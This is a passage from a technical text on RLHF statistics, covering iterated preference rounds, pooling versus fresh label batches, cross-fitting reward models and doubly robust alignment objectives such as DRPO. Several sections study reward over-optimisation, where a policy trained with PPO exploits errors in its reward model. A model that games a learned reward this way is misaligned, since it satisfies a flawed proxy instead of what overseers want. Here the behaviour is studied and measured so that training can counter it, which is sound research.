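The methods so far divide an existing dataset, but many pipelines collect comparisons in rounds. In each round, the current policy writes pairs of responses, labellers compare them, and the developer refits the reward model and trains the policy against it. The updated policy then writes the responses for the next round. According to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023), Anthropic and Meta typically repeated this cycle about once a week.

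The developer can fit each reward model to the newest batch alone (batch splitting) or to all the labels collected so far. Batch splitting has a drawback even though new labels arrive anyway, because it uses each label in only one fit.

### How earlier labels affect later data

Suppose labellers in the first round happen to prefer the longer response a little too often. The reward model then overrates length, the policy learns to write long responses, and most of the second round's comparisons are between long responses. Noise in the first round's labels has therefore influenced which responses labellers see in the second. As a result, the pooled comparisons from both rounds don't meet the likelihood lemma's requirement of independent draws from a fixed distribution.

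However, the noise in the second round's labels is new. Given two responses, the labeller's choice is a fresh draw from the Bradley-Terry model, regardless of why the policy generated those two.

Batch splitting is easy to analyse because, conditional on the earlier rounds, the policy that generates the responses is fixed. If the prompts are also new, the batch is an independent sample, and the likelihood lemma applies to a reward model fitted to that batch alone. For the bound to hold in all $T$ rounds at once, we give each round a failure probability of $\delta/T$, which loosens the bound only slightly. With $\log|\mathcal R| = 50$, a 5% overall failure probability and five rounds, the log term rises from 53.0 to 54.6, so the bound on the MSE grows by 3%.

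Batch splitting separates rounds from each other, but not reward learning from policy optimisation within a round. The newest batch contains responses from the previous policy, and PPO uses the resulting reward model to train the next policy. That policy again moves towards responses that the reward model scores too highly, and these errors show up only in the following batch. The analysis of each round therefore still needs the uniform bound and the coverage coefficient.

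### Pooling and martingales

Pooling needs a different argument. With linear rewards, the error in the fitted weights again depends largely on the sum of $e_i z_i$, where $e_i$ is the noise in the label of comparison $i$ and $z_i$ is now the difference between the two responses' feature vectors. Earlier labels influence $z_i$, but the policy has written both responses before the labeller chooses, so

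$$\mathbb{E}[e_i z_i \mid z_i \text{ and all earlier comparisons}] = 0.$$

A running total of such terms is a martingale, meaning that its next step averages zero given everything so far. Martingale versions of Hoeffding's inequality bound the total's distance from zero at the same rate as for independent steps, so pooled data support the same kind of error bound as independent data. The argument would fail for Lee and colleagues' low-rank method without its sample split, because a label's noise could then affect the $z_i$ that multiplies it.

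Pooled data can still be misleading about responses that survived earlier rounds. Suppose a response beats a fixed alternative half of the time. It gets one label in the first round, and the developer keeps it only if it wins. If it survives, it gets four more labels. Its pooled win rate then averages 0.6, because its first label is always a win, whereas the four new labels alone average 0.5.

Even so, the pooled rate is more accurate. Its mean squared error is 0.050, against 0.0625 for the new labels alone, because including the old label removes more noise than it adds bias. The new labels alone are more accurate when the true win rate is below 4/13, or about 31%, which means the response needed a lot of luck to survive. Such responses seldom survive in this example, but they may well matter more in RLHF, because policy optimisation searches a huge number of responses for those the reward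 model overrates.

### Five rounds of 2,000 comparisons

Suppose the developer can afford $n = 10{,}000$ labels and spreads them evenly over $T = 5$ rounds. The table gives the bound $2D\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$ on the suboptimality gap if every batch covers the relevant policies equally well. As before, it assumes an MSE of 0.01 with all 10,000 labels and a coverage coefficient of 3.

| Round | Labels in the fit, fresh batch | Bound | Labels in the fit, pooled | Bound |
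|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1.34 | 2,000 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 2,000 | 1.34 | 4,000 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1.34 | 6,000 | 0.77 |
| 4 | 2,000 | 1.34 | 8,000 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 1.34 | 10,000 | 0.60 |

In the last round, using fresh batches rather than pooling multiplies the MSE by $T$ and this bound by $\sqrt T$, which is 2.24 for $T = 5$. Where the faster rate applies, the bound grows by a factor of five, from 0.09 to 0.45 at $\beta = 1$. Pooling takes more computing time, because its five fits process 30,000 comparisons in total rather than 10,000.

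The batches won't cover the newest policy equally well, and older comparisons may contain little information about its responses. This reduces the benefit of pooling, but pooling still doesn't make the bound worse. The likelihood lemma limits the total squared error over the pool, and the error on any one batch can't exceed that total. The MSE on the responses in the newest batch is therefore at most five times the pool's average, or 0.05, the same bound the fresh batch alone would give.

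This argument assumes that some reward function in the class is correct for every round. If the reward model is too simple to describe both old and new responses, the pooled fit is a compromise between them. A fit on only the newest batch can then be more accurate on the new responses, even though it uses fewer labels.

Pooling data across rounds is sometimes the only workable option. In the online algorithm in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), each round adds a single comparison, so a fresh batch would contain only one label. The developer instead refits the reward model to all the comparisons collected so far.

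### Pooled fits with deliberate exploration

Xiong and colleagues see coverage as the main problem with a fixed dataset, because a finite set of comparisons can hardly cover all prompts and responses. They mention the dependence between the reward model's error and the learned policy as a further, technical difficulty. They use pessimism for fixed data, as Zhu and colleagues did, and pool the batches from repeated rounds.

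Their online algorithm runs for $T$ rounds of $m$ comparisons each and can begin with an existing dataset. Each reward model is fitted to all the comparisons so far. One policy, called the main agent, maximises the KL-regularised score under the newest reward model and writes one response in each pair. A second policy, the enhancer, writes the other. If the starting dataset already covers the best policy well, the enhancer can be the reference policy. Otherwise, it generates responses whose difference from the main agent's is most uncertain given the comparisons so far, and it may move away from the main agent only as far as the information gained justifies.

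The proof relies on pooling because it measures uncertainty against all the comparisons labelled so far. With linear rewards, each labelled comparison permanently reduces uncertainty in its direction, so high uncertainty cannot recur indefinitely. For example, with three features and a regularisation constant of 1, the uncertainty of a new comparison is at most 1, and the paper's lemma implies that it can exceed 0.5 no more than 68 times, however long training lasts. With fresh batches, this limit would not hold, because uncertainty could return whenever the policy changed.

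For $d$ features, they prove that at least one of the $T$ main agents has a gap of order $\varepsilon$, without any assumption about an existing dataset. Each batch must have size $d/(\gamma^2\varepsilon^2)$, where $1/\gamma$ is the same kind of flatness factor as $\kappa$ and is about 5 for small rewards. The number of rounds must satisfy $T \ge d\log T$, which presumably refers to the larger solution, since a single round satisfies it trivially. For three features, five rounds are enough, and with 2,000 comparisons per round $\varepsilon$ is about 0.20, ignoring constants and logarithms.

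This accuracy depends on the batch size $m$ rather than on the total of 10,000, even though every fit uses the pooled data. The rounds ensure coverage, and the guarantee holds even if most of the pool concerns other responses. The theorem also doesn't show which of the five policies is the good one. The algorithm picks it on a validation set, so the developer has to keep some data out of the pool.

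The uncertainty has no formula for neural networks, so Xiong and colleagues suggest heuristics. For example, the enhancer can draw several responses from the main agent and submit the one with the highest score. If it draws eight, its KL divergence from the main agent is at most 1.2. Ordinary iterated pipelines explore less than this. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) criticises them for relying passively on the policy's own randomness to produce informative comparisons.

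### Two batches with different purposes

Zhao and colleagues need only two rounds if the reference policy has good coverage. The reference policy generates the first batch, and the policy optimised for the resulting reward model generates the second. The required sample size, about $D^2/\beta^2 + 1/(\beta\varepsilon)$, has one term for each batch.

A rough calculation shows why. The reward model's error on any response is at most $D\sqrt{\mathrm{MSE}}$, so an MSE of $\beta^2/D^2$ keeps the error within $\beta$. Reaching that MSE takes on the order of $D^2/\beta^2$ comparisons. Reward errors of at most $\beta$ change each response's probability under the closed-form policy by at most a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4. The intermediate policy therefore already resembles the best one, and its responses cover the best policy regardless of $D$. The second batch then needs only about $1/(\beta\varepsilon)$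 comparisons. In the earlier example with 5,600 comparisons, 3,600 would go to the first batch and 2,000 to the second.

The first reward model can use only the first batch, but the calculation favours pooling both batches for the final one. The final reward model also has to be roughly correct on every response, or the policy trained against it could drift towards responses that the second batch barely covers. The comparisons from the reference policy protect against this, so a developer who discarded them would need another safeguard.

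The second batch comes from a better policy and so has better coverage, which removes the factor of $D^2$ from the number of comparisons that a fixed dataset would need to reach the target accuracy.

### New labels in every phase

Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2024) use fresh batches in *Exploration-Driven Policy Optimization in RLHF*. They study problems in which an agent takes a sequence of actions and labellers compare whole sequences, called trajectories. In each of $N$ phases, the algorithm collects $M$ new comparisons and fits the reward model to that phase's labels alone. It then trains the next policy against this fixed reward model, with a bonus for actions that earlier policies seldom tried.

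Each batch contains only new labels, but they cover behaviour from the whole history of training. In every comparison, one trajectory comes from a policy picked at random from all those so far, and the other comes from a fixed baseline policy.

Du and colleagues guarantee that the average of the learned policies is within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, apart from an approximation error that more data cannot remove. The reward-learning term in their bound is proportional to $\sqrt N/M^{1/4}$, where $N$ is the number of phases and $M$ is the number of comparisons in each. With five phases of 2,000 comparisons, this term would be a third smaller if every fit could use all 10,000 labels. Spreading the 10,000 labels over ten phases instead of five raises it by 68%, though a separate exploration term shrinks as $1/N$.

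Pooling the batches could provide almost the same coverage with more labels. If each phase compared only the newest policy with the baseline, the pool would contain equal numbers of comparisons from every past policy, and the last fit would use $N$ times as many comparisons as a single batch provides. A martingale argument should handle the dependence between batches. In Du and colleagues' simulation, pooling 30 phases of 2,500 comparisons would give the last fit 75,000 labels to estimate 110 weights.

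They accept this drawback because labels are a small part of their data. With 100 policy updates per phase, the simulation uses about 15 million trajectories, or roughly 200 for each label. That volume matters when trajectories are expensive, but in RLHF for language models, labels are the expensive part, so using each one only once is harder to justify.

### Is the gain from independence or coverage?

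A new batch differs from the old ones in two ways. Its labels played no part in training the policy that wrote its responses, and its responses are closer to what the policy writes now. A developer who compares repeated rounds with one-off training sees the combined effect of both differences.

Xiong and colleagues hold the number of labels constant. In their experiments on helpfulness, the offline methods have 77,000 comparisons of responses from one starting model. The hybrid method starts with 25,000 of these and can collect 52,000 new ones during training. A 13-billion-parameter reward model supplies the labels in place of people. They report that their iterative methods outperform DPO on fixed data. More labels can't explain that advantage, so it presumably comes from choosing better responses to label, particularly as their algorithm keeps using the old comparisons when it refits.

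*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) directly compared pooled and fresh data. Like *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), it used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. This lets researchers measure quality, as the gold model defines it, at every point in training.

Wolf and colleagues used a 410-million-parameter Pythia model as the policy, learned reward models with 70 million or 160 million parameters, and a gold model with 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the current policy generated pairs of responses to 1,000 AlpacaFarm instructions, and the gold model labelled them. The researchers then trained a new reward model for five epochs and the policy for 6,000 PPO steps. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.0001, so it did little to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. They ran most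 configurations with eight random seeds and evaluated the policies on 2,000 other instructions.

PPO took its prompts from a separate, unlabelled part of AlpacaFarm, so reward learning and policy optimisation never shared prompts. However, the algorithm as written collects comparisons on the same instructions in every round, so each later batch had new responses and labels but no new prompts.

They carried the comparisons forward in three ways, always starting the policy from the same supervised model and using only the newest reward model:

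| Data for the reward model | Comparisons in round four | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Newest batch only | 1,000 | Much better than after one round |
| Equal sample from all batches | 1,000 | Slightly better than the newest batch |
| All batches concatenated | 4,000 | Best, most clearly at KL divergences of 50 to 200 |

After a single round, the gold score collapsed and became negative once the KL divergence from the starting model passed about 200. With each of the three methods, the fourth-round policy kept a positive score even at high divergences. Concatenation was already ahead in the second round.

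The table allows a rough separation of the effects. Round one and round four with the newest batch both use 1,000 comparisons and start from the same policy, so the large improvement between them must come mostly from newer responses, although the newest-batch configuration is the one with only four seeds. Replacing some of the newest comparisons with old ones did no harm, so an old comparison was about as useful as a new one. This makes sense because every round restarted from the supervised model, and the policy passed through its earlier behaviour again. Concatenation added 3,000 comparisons and improved the result further. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* likewise cites evidence that more training data reduces over-optimisation.

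These results do not suggest a large benefit from independence. If labels that had shaped earlier policies were harmful, the newest batch should have beaten the equal sample, but it did slightly worse. However, one fixed gold model supplied every label, so the data lack the noise that human disagreement adds. A cleaner test would keep the old responses and collect new human labels for them. Coverage and sample size would not change, so any improvement would come from independence.

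### Reward functions and starting policies

Developers can also reuse old data indirectly by keeping the reward models trained on it. Wolf and colleagues tried averaging the scores of all the reward models so far, averaging their parameters, and taking the lowest score. With 70-million-parameter reward models, averaging scores or parameters did no better overall than using the newest model alone. With 160 million parameters, averaging scores and taking the lowest score both came close to concatenation by the fourth round. Keeping old reward models may therefore partly replace keeping the comparisons, for instance when a developer must delete user data. But combining scores requires running every reward model during PPO.

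Results depended heavily on the policy each round started from. Restarting from the supervised model every time was the most reliable choice. When each round continued from the previous policy, with comparisons sampled equally from all rounds, the policy over-optimised again in round two, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four. Interpolating between the previous round's starting and final parameters gave steady improvement on average but did not fix the worst runs. Even when new labels correct the reward model, a policy that has collapsed onto a narrow set of responses may remain collapsed.

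Improvements levelled off after about three rounds, and every method still showed some over-optimisation after four. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, since averages can hide errors among the highest-scoring responses. In the concatenated runs, the two distributions drew closer early in each round, then separated again as the policy moved further from its starting point. This fits with the dependence inside each round, which no method of carrying data forward removes.

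### Keeping or discarding old comparisons

Keeping old comparisons also prevents the reward model from forgetting what it learned in earlier rounds. Suppose the policy learns to pad its answers in round two, and labellers penalise the padding. By round four the policy has stopped, so the newest batch contains no padded answers. A reward model fitted only to that batch is not trained to penalise padding, and PPO may well reintroduce it.

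Wolf and colleagues discuss when repeated retraining converges to a stable reward model. A reward model is stable if training a policy against it, collecting comparisons from that policy and refitting gives the same reward model. Retraining converges if the loss is well behaved and small changes in the reward model change the policy's responses only slightly. They point out that PPO generally violates the condition on the policy, so convergence isn't guaranteed. Pooling comparisons across rounds doesn't satisfy that condition either, but it keeps the evidence against tricks the policy used before.

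Practice in at least one large deployment is consistent with this. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), an account of improving conversational models in production, describes reward models trained on every batch up to a given date. A reward model's accuracy on a batch rises once that batch is added to its training data, while its accuracy on older batches stays level or improves slightly. The version of 29 December 2024 reached 74.2% on that date's static comparisons and 66.9% on those from interactive chats.

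The paper concludes that each batch captures fairly distinct preferences. If so, new comparisons don't replace old ones, and one reward model can fit both. The results don't show whether the old batches also improve accuracy on new responses. To find out, the developers would have to train another reward model on the newest batch alone and test both models on comparisons that neither was trained on.

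Old comparisons are worth dropping when the labelling standard has changed, for instance after a developer gives labellers new instructions about refusals. The martingale argument assumes one true reward throughout. If the standard has changed, more labels make the pooled fit a more precise estimate of a mixture of both standards rather than of the new one. The developer can then relabel the old responses under the new instructions, which keeps their coverage but uses part of the label budget.

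## Cross-fitting the reward model

With a single split, each comparison either trains the reward model or is used in the policy stage. Cross-fitting lets every comparison do both, by scoring each fold with a reward model fitted on the other folds. The method comes from causal inference, and only part of its benefit carries over to RLHF.

### Keeping an observation's noise out of its own score

Suppose a shop wants to know how much a discount raises spending. Customers who get discounts differ from those who don't, so an analyst has to adjust for age, past purchases and perhaps hundreds of other characteristics. Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues (2016), in *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters*, write such problems as

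$$Y = \theta D + g(X) + U, \qquad D = m(X) + V,$$

where $Y$ is spending, $D$ the discount, $X$ the customer's characteristics, and $U$ and $V$ are noise. The analyst wants only $\theta$. The functions $g$ and $m$ are nuisance functions, which the analyst must estimate to get $\theta$ but doesn't otherwise care about. Any machine-learning method will do for them. The analyst then subtracts the estimates $\hat g(X)$ from $Y$ and $\hat m(X)$ from $D$, and estimates $\theta$ from what remains.

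This can fail even when $\hat g$ is very accurate. In a deliberately artificial example, Chernozhukov and colleagues let $\hat g$ absorb a small share of each observation's deviation $Y_i - g(X_i)$. If the share is a tenth, then

$$Y_i - \hat g(X_i) = 0.9\,(Y_i - g(X_i)) = 0.9\,(\theta D_i + U_i),$$

so the estimate of $\theta$ comes out 10% too small. With 10,000 observations, and with $\theta$ and both noise variances equal to 1, the sampling error in $\theta$ is only about 0.01. The bias is ten times that.

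Fitting $\hat g$ on other observations removes the bias because the error of $\hat g$ at $X_i$ then can't depend on the noise $V_i$, so the products $V_i(\hat g(X_i) - g(X_i))$ average to zero. A plain split leaves only half the data for estimating $\theta$, so Chernozhukov and colleagues swap the two halves, repeat the procedure and average the two estimates. They call this cross-fitting. In their simulation, it eliminated the bias, and the estimates varied about as much as those from the full sample.

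They also consider a uniform bound over every function the learning method might return, which the earlier sections used to justify reusing data. They object that such bounds restrict how complex the functions can be. In one problem that uses a sparse linear model with $s$ relevant variables, the analysis without splitting requires $s^2$ to be much smaller than the number of observations $n$, while the analysis with splitting only requires $s$ to be much smaller than $n$. For 10,000 observations, $s$ must be well under 100 without splitting and well under 10,000 with it.

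The equivalent problem in RLHF starts when a labeller mistakenly picks the worse of two answers. The reward model fits that label and overrates the answer. During PPO training on the same prompt, the policy samples similar answers and PPO reinforces them. With cross-fitting, the reward model that scores answers to this prompt was not trained on the mistaken label.

### Orthogonality and the product of two errors

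Flexible methods smooth their estimates to avoid fitting noise, so $\hat g$ is wrong even on new data. Cross-fitting does not reduce this error. The remedy is to choose an estimator that is barely sensitive to it.

Let $\psi(W;\theta,\eta)$ be a function of one observation $W$, the target $\theta$ and the nuisance functions $\eta$, whose average is zero at the true values $\theta_0$ and $\eta_0$. The estimate of $\theta$ is the value that makes the sample average of $\psi$ zero. The function is Neyman orthogonal if a small error in the nuisance functions doesn't change its average to first order:

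$$\frac{\partial}{\partial r}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\psi(W;\theta_0,\eta_0+r(\eta-\eta_0))\big]\Big|_{r=0}=0.$$

An example with numerical ratings shows what this achieves. A reference policy wrote $n$ answers $y_i$ to one prompt, readers gave them ratings $z_i$, and the developer wants the average rating $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ that a new policy $\pi$ would receive. The plug-in estimate is $\mathbb{E}_\pi[\hat r]$, the average under a fitted reward model, and its error is the reward model's whole error on the policy's answers. The doubly robust estimate corrects it with the ratings themselves:

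$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r] + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \hat w(y_i)\,\big(z_i-\hat r(y_i)\big).$$

Here $\hat w$ estimates the importance weight $w=\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is large for answers that the new policy writes more often than the reference policy did. Averages under $\pi$ equal $w$-weighted averages under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so if the estimates of $r$ and $w$ come from other data, the expected error is

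$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[(\hat w-w)(r-\hat r)\big].$$

The error in the corrected estimate vanishes if either the reward model or the weights are exact, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust. If both are wrong, its size is the product of their errors. Suppose the reward model is 0.1 too high on every answer and the weights are 20% too large. The plug-in estimate is then 0.1 too high, and the correction subtracts $1.2\times0.1=0.12$, which leaves an error of −0.02.

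Both estimates can converge slowly because their errors multiply. If each has a root mean squared error of $n^{-1/4}$, the product is $1/\sqrt n$. With 10,000 observations, each error is 0.1 and the product is 0.01. This tolerance is useful because only coarse convergence rates are known for many promising methods, as *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (2025) points out. Its simulations show that estimates without orthogonality can be substantially biased and give badly distorted confidence intervals.

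### From estimating a value to choosing a policy

*Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) uses cross-fitted scores and past records to choose a policy for yes-or-no decisions, such as whom to offer job training. Each person gets a doubly robust score for the benefit of training. Suppose the fitted models predict that a person will earn 12 with training and 10 without, a benefit of 2. The person received training and earned 13, which is 1 more than predicted. That difference counts double because only half of all similar people received training, so the score is 2 + 2 = 4. Individual scores are very noisy but nearly right on average.

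Athey and Wager score each person using models fitted on the other folds, then pool all the scores and fit one policy to everyone. This second step is the part that matters for RLHF. Chernozhukov and colleagues could average their two estimates because $\theta$ is a number, but averaging two policies makes little sense.

They bound the expected gap to the best policy in the class by a constant times $\sqrt{d/n}$, times a factor for the noise in the scores, where $d$ is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, a measure of the policy class's flexibility. The nuisance models can come from any method, as long as they converge uniformly and the product of their root mean squared errors shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt n$. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) obtains the $1/\sqrt n$ rate under the same kind of product condition for a distributionally robust value,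 which guards against a change in the population.

The theorem also requires bounded weights, a condition similar to a finite coverage coefficient, and an exact optimum over the policy class. Neither the exact optimum nor the theorem's restriction to yes-or-no decisions holds for a language model trained with PPO.

### A K-fold procedure for RLHF

Applied to RLHF, the method would work as follows. This is a construction from the general theory rather than an established recipe.

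1. Assign each prompt, with all its responses and labels, to one of $K$ folds. Near-duplicates go into the same fold.
2. For each fold $k$, fit a reward model $\hat r_{-k}$ to the comparisons in the other $K-1$ folds.
3. During policy optimisation, score each rollout with the reward model that did not train on its prompt.
4. Centre the scores within each prompt.
5. Train a single policy on the prompts from all folds.

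If $k(i)$ is the fold of prompt $x_i$ and $\tilde r$ a centred score, the policy maximises

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x_i)}\big[\tilde r_{-k(i)}(x_i,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x_i)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x_i)\big)\Big].$$

Small training choices, such as when to stop, can undo the separation. If the developer stops training $\hat r_{-k}$ when its accuracy on fold $k$ peaks, fold $k$'s labels have influenced the model that scores fold $k$. The developer should choose the stopping point using a validation set inside the other folds, or fix the number of epochs beforehand.

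Fresh, unlabelled prompts don't belong to any fold, so all $K$ models can score responses to them and the developer can average the scores. Averaging recovers most of the precision lost by training each model on less data. For a sample mean, for example, the average of the $K$ leave-one-fold-out estimates equals the estimate from all the data.

### Centring the scores

The reward's zero point is arbitrary, so each of the $K$ models can add its own offset $c_k(x)$ to the rewards of all responses to a prompt $x$. These offsets don't change the exact solution, but PPO works from samples, where the offsets can obscure the reward differences between responses that it should learn from.

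Suppose scores for responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 1, and the two reward models' scores are offset by 5 points. After the developer subtracts the batch average, half the prompts score 2.5 too high and half 2.5 too low. PPO then reinforces nearly every response to the first half and discourages nearly every response to the second. These effects cancel on average, but the mean squared score rises from 1 to $1+2.5^2=7.25$, so PPO needs roughly seven times as many rollouts for an equally precise gradient.

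PPO normally trains a second network to predict the score from the prompt, then subtracts that prediction from the actual score. This doesn't help much here because the developer assigned the folds at random, so a prompt's text doesn't indicate which model will score it, and the network would have to memorise the assignment.

The developer can instead draw $M$ responses $y_1,\dots,y_M$ to each prompt from the reference policy and subtract their average score under the same reward model:

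$$\tilde r_{-k}(x,y)=\hat r_{-k}(x,y)-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\hat r_{-k}(x,y_j).$$

A score of zero then means that an answer is as good as the reference policy's average answer, in every fold. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their single reward model so that demonstrations averaged zero. Doing the same to each fold's model removes only the average offset and leaves the part that varies between prompts. Algorithms that compare several rollouts on the same prompt already remove the whole offset.

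Centring doesn't equalise the spread of the scores. If one model is overconfident and doubles every score difference, the prompts it scores in effect get half the KL penalty of the others. The $K$ models should therefore use the same training settings.

### What the folds cost

With five folds and 10,000 comparisons, each reward model trains on 8,000. If the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, it is 12% larger than when training on all 10,000, compared with 41% larger for an even split. Cross-fitting requires training five reward models instead of one.

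| Folds | Comparisons per model | Error of order $1/\sqrt n$ | Error of order $1/n$ | Comparisons processed in one pass by all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5,000 | × 1.41 | × 2.00 | 10,000 |
| 5 | 8,000 | × 1.12 | × 1.25 | 40,000 |
| 10 | 9,000 | × 1.05 | × 1.11 | 90,000 |
| 20 | 9,500 | × 1.03 | × 1.05 | 190,000 |

Five folds is a sensible default. Two folds lose as much accuracy as an even split, and going from five to ten more than doubles the training compute to save about six more points. Policy optimisation also needs all the reward models available, and five models with 6 billion 16-bit parameters each take up 60 gigabytes.

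In the running example, cross-fitting with five folds raises the bound on the suboptimality gap to 0.67, from 0.60 with full reuse. The full-reuse bound already held for a policy trained on the same data as the reward model, so by that analysis cross-fitting loosens the bound without any benefit.

The earlier analysis depends on the size of the reward class, which makes its bounds meaningless for a language model. Cross-fitting removes this dependence because, given the other folds, $\hat r_{-k}$ is a fixed function, so Hoeffding's inequality applies to it on fold $k$ without $\log|\mathcal R|$. But each fold has only 2,000 prompts, so with $\log|\Pi|=50$, applying the inequality directly to each fold bounds the prompt error at 0.118, which is worse than the 0.072 for full reuse.

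Athey and Wager's proof starts from the scores that the true nuisance functions would give, and the same approach works here. Under the true reward, the error from sampling prompts can be bounded with all 10,000 prompts and is at most 0.052. Only the reward model's errors need to be bounded fold by fold. If they lie between −0.1 and 0.1, Hoeffding's inequality limits the deviation of their average from its expectation to 0.024. The total is 0.076 regardless of the size of the reward class, whereas the joint bound for full reuse grows with the class and reaches 0.113 at $\log|\mathcal R|=200$. The reward model's expected error on the policy's responses must be added to both bounds.

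Cross-fitting also gives a held-out accuracy based on all 10,000 comparisons, because each reward model can predict the labels in the fold it wasn't trained on.

### Errors that remain

The plain K-fold procedure removes only the influence of a prompt's own labels. It is not orthogonal, because it uses $\hat r_{-k}$ as a plug-in score. A reward error of 0.1 on the policy's responses therefore still causes an error of about 0.1 in the policy's estimated value.

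Cross-fitting doesn't remove the winner's curse. If a reward model trained on other folds scores the ten equally good responses, the highest score is still 0.77 too high on average.

Cross-fitting does not fix poor coverage either. If no comparison in any fold includes a 3,000-word answer, all five models have to extrapolate to score one. Their scores may well be similar, because the models start from the same pretrained network and any two of them share 6,000 of their 8,000 comparisons, so agreement is weak evidence that the scores are right. If most labellers prefer long answers, that preference would also appear in every fold.

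Cross-fitting also doesn't fully separate a label from its own prompt. With five folds, a label in the first fold affects the four reward models that score prompts in the other folds. The policy learns from those scores and applies what it learned to prompts in the first fold too. Athey and Wager's proof holds despite this because it covers all policies in a limited class, but a language model's policy class isn't limited in any useful sense.

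Discarding a prompt's own labels also reduces the reward model's accuracy on that prompt, because reward models tend to be more accurate near their training data. If the model generalises badly, this loss could outweigh the protection from noise.

Cross-fitting uses every prompt and label to produce the final policy, so no data remain for an independent evaluation. Out-of-fold accuracy measures how well the reward models perform, not the policy. The policy's average out-of-fold score can't replace an independent evaluation either, because training maximised that score. The developer therefore still has to set aside evaluation data before making the folds.

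### Doubly robust training on ratings

Two methods for language models add the missing correction term. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) uses texts with numerical ratings rather than comparisons. Its objective, DR-CPO, is essentially the doubly robust estimate for ratings given above, except that it computes the plug-in term by reweighting texts from a fixed language model. A simpler version, CPO, uses only weighted ratings and no reward model.

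Readers on a crowdsourcing platform receive texts at random, so the developer knows how likely each text was to appear. These known probabilities make the estimate unbiased even if the reward model is bad. The reward model reduces variance if it predicts ratings reasonably well and the developer samples many more texts than there are ratings.

The theory assumes that the developer fits the reward model, and any estimated text probabilities, on a separate sample. In the experiments, however, Lin and colleagues estimated the text probabilities with a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on the same rated texts, because that worked better in practice. They do not describe splitting the data into folds.

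They trained the same kind of model on two datasets and had GPT-4 compare the outputs on 2,000 prompts each. For reducing hate speech, DR-CPO beat a method that relies on the reward model alone in 56.0% of comparisons, with a 95% interval from 53.8% to 58.2%. Against CPO it won 51.8%, which is within the margin of error. The other task was to write persuasive texts about the Hong Kong protests, where ratings were hard to predict. There DR-CPO lost to CPO, winning 44.1%, and even to the fine-tuned model it had started from, winning 47.7%. A weak reward model apparently added noise. (GPT-4 agreed with human judges slightly more than they agreed with each other, but nobody agreed much: the agreement scores were about 0.2, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.)

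Lin and colleagues also trained the reward models on ratings with the sign reversed. As expected, the method that relies on the reward model alone got worse, and the version with correct ratings beat the version with reversed ones 54.6% of the time. DR-CPO got better, and its correct version won only 45.6% of the time. They don't explain this improvement, and double robustness implies only that a reversed reward model causes no bias. Under their variance formula, an exactly reversed model makes the term it was supposed to shrink four times as large as it would be with no model. The interval for the DR-CPO win rate runs from 41.6% to 49.6%, so the improvement could be a fluke of one training run.

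### Doubly robust training on comparisons

Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, adapt the idea to comparisons in a method called DRPO. It maximises the probability that the policy's answer beats one from the reference policy, minus a KL penalty. Let $\hat g(x,y,y')$ be the predicted probability that a labeller prefers $y$ to $y'$. For a comparison of $y_1$ and $y_2$ whose label $z$ is 1 if $y_1$ won and 0 otherwise, the contribution to the estimate is

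$$\frac12\sum_{a=1}^{2}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\hat g(x,y,y_a)\big]+\frac12\left(\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)\big(z-\hat g(x,y_1,y_2)\big).$$

The sum is the plug-in part, and the rest is the correction. Suppose the model predicted that $y_1$ had a 60% chance of winning, and $y_1$ won. The surprise is then 0.4. If the policy is twice as likely as the reference to write $y_1$ and half as likely to write $y_2$, the correction is $\tfrac12(2-0.5)\times0.4=0.3$. Because $\hat g$ is a probability, arbitrary shifts in the reward cancel, so no centring is needed.

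Xu and colleagues bound DRPO's suboptimality gap, assuming that the Bradley-Terry model holds, that the probability ratios are bounded, and that the policy class has a finite complexity $v$. The bound adds terms for the KL penalty and for $\sqrt{v/n}$ to the product of the errors in the reward model and the reference policy. In place of this product, the bound for PPO has the reward error alone, and the bound for DPO has the reference policy's error alone. If the reward error is 0.1 and the reference policy error is 0.2, then, ignoring constants, the term is 0.02 for DRPO, 0.1 for PPO and 0.2 for DPO. A developer who generated the responses and kept their probabilities knows the reference policy exactly, so the product is zero. Label noise still contributes through $\sqrt{v/n}$, which for a language model is as useless numerically as the earlier bounds.

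They tested the estimate itself on film reviews, where a sentiment classifier supplied the true preferences. To create the incorrect versions, they replaced the preference model with random numbers and the reference policy with a model that had not been fine-tuned. The table gives root mean squared errors for a 7-billion-parameter model, computed from the published squared errors.

| Preference model | Reference policy | 500 comparisons | 3,000 comparisons |
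|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 0.047 | 0.020 |
| Random | Correct | 0.158 | 0.129 |
| Correct | Not fine-tuned | 0.259 | 0.092 |
| Random | Not fine-tuned | 0.515 | 0.214 |

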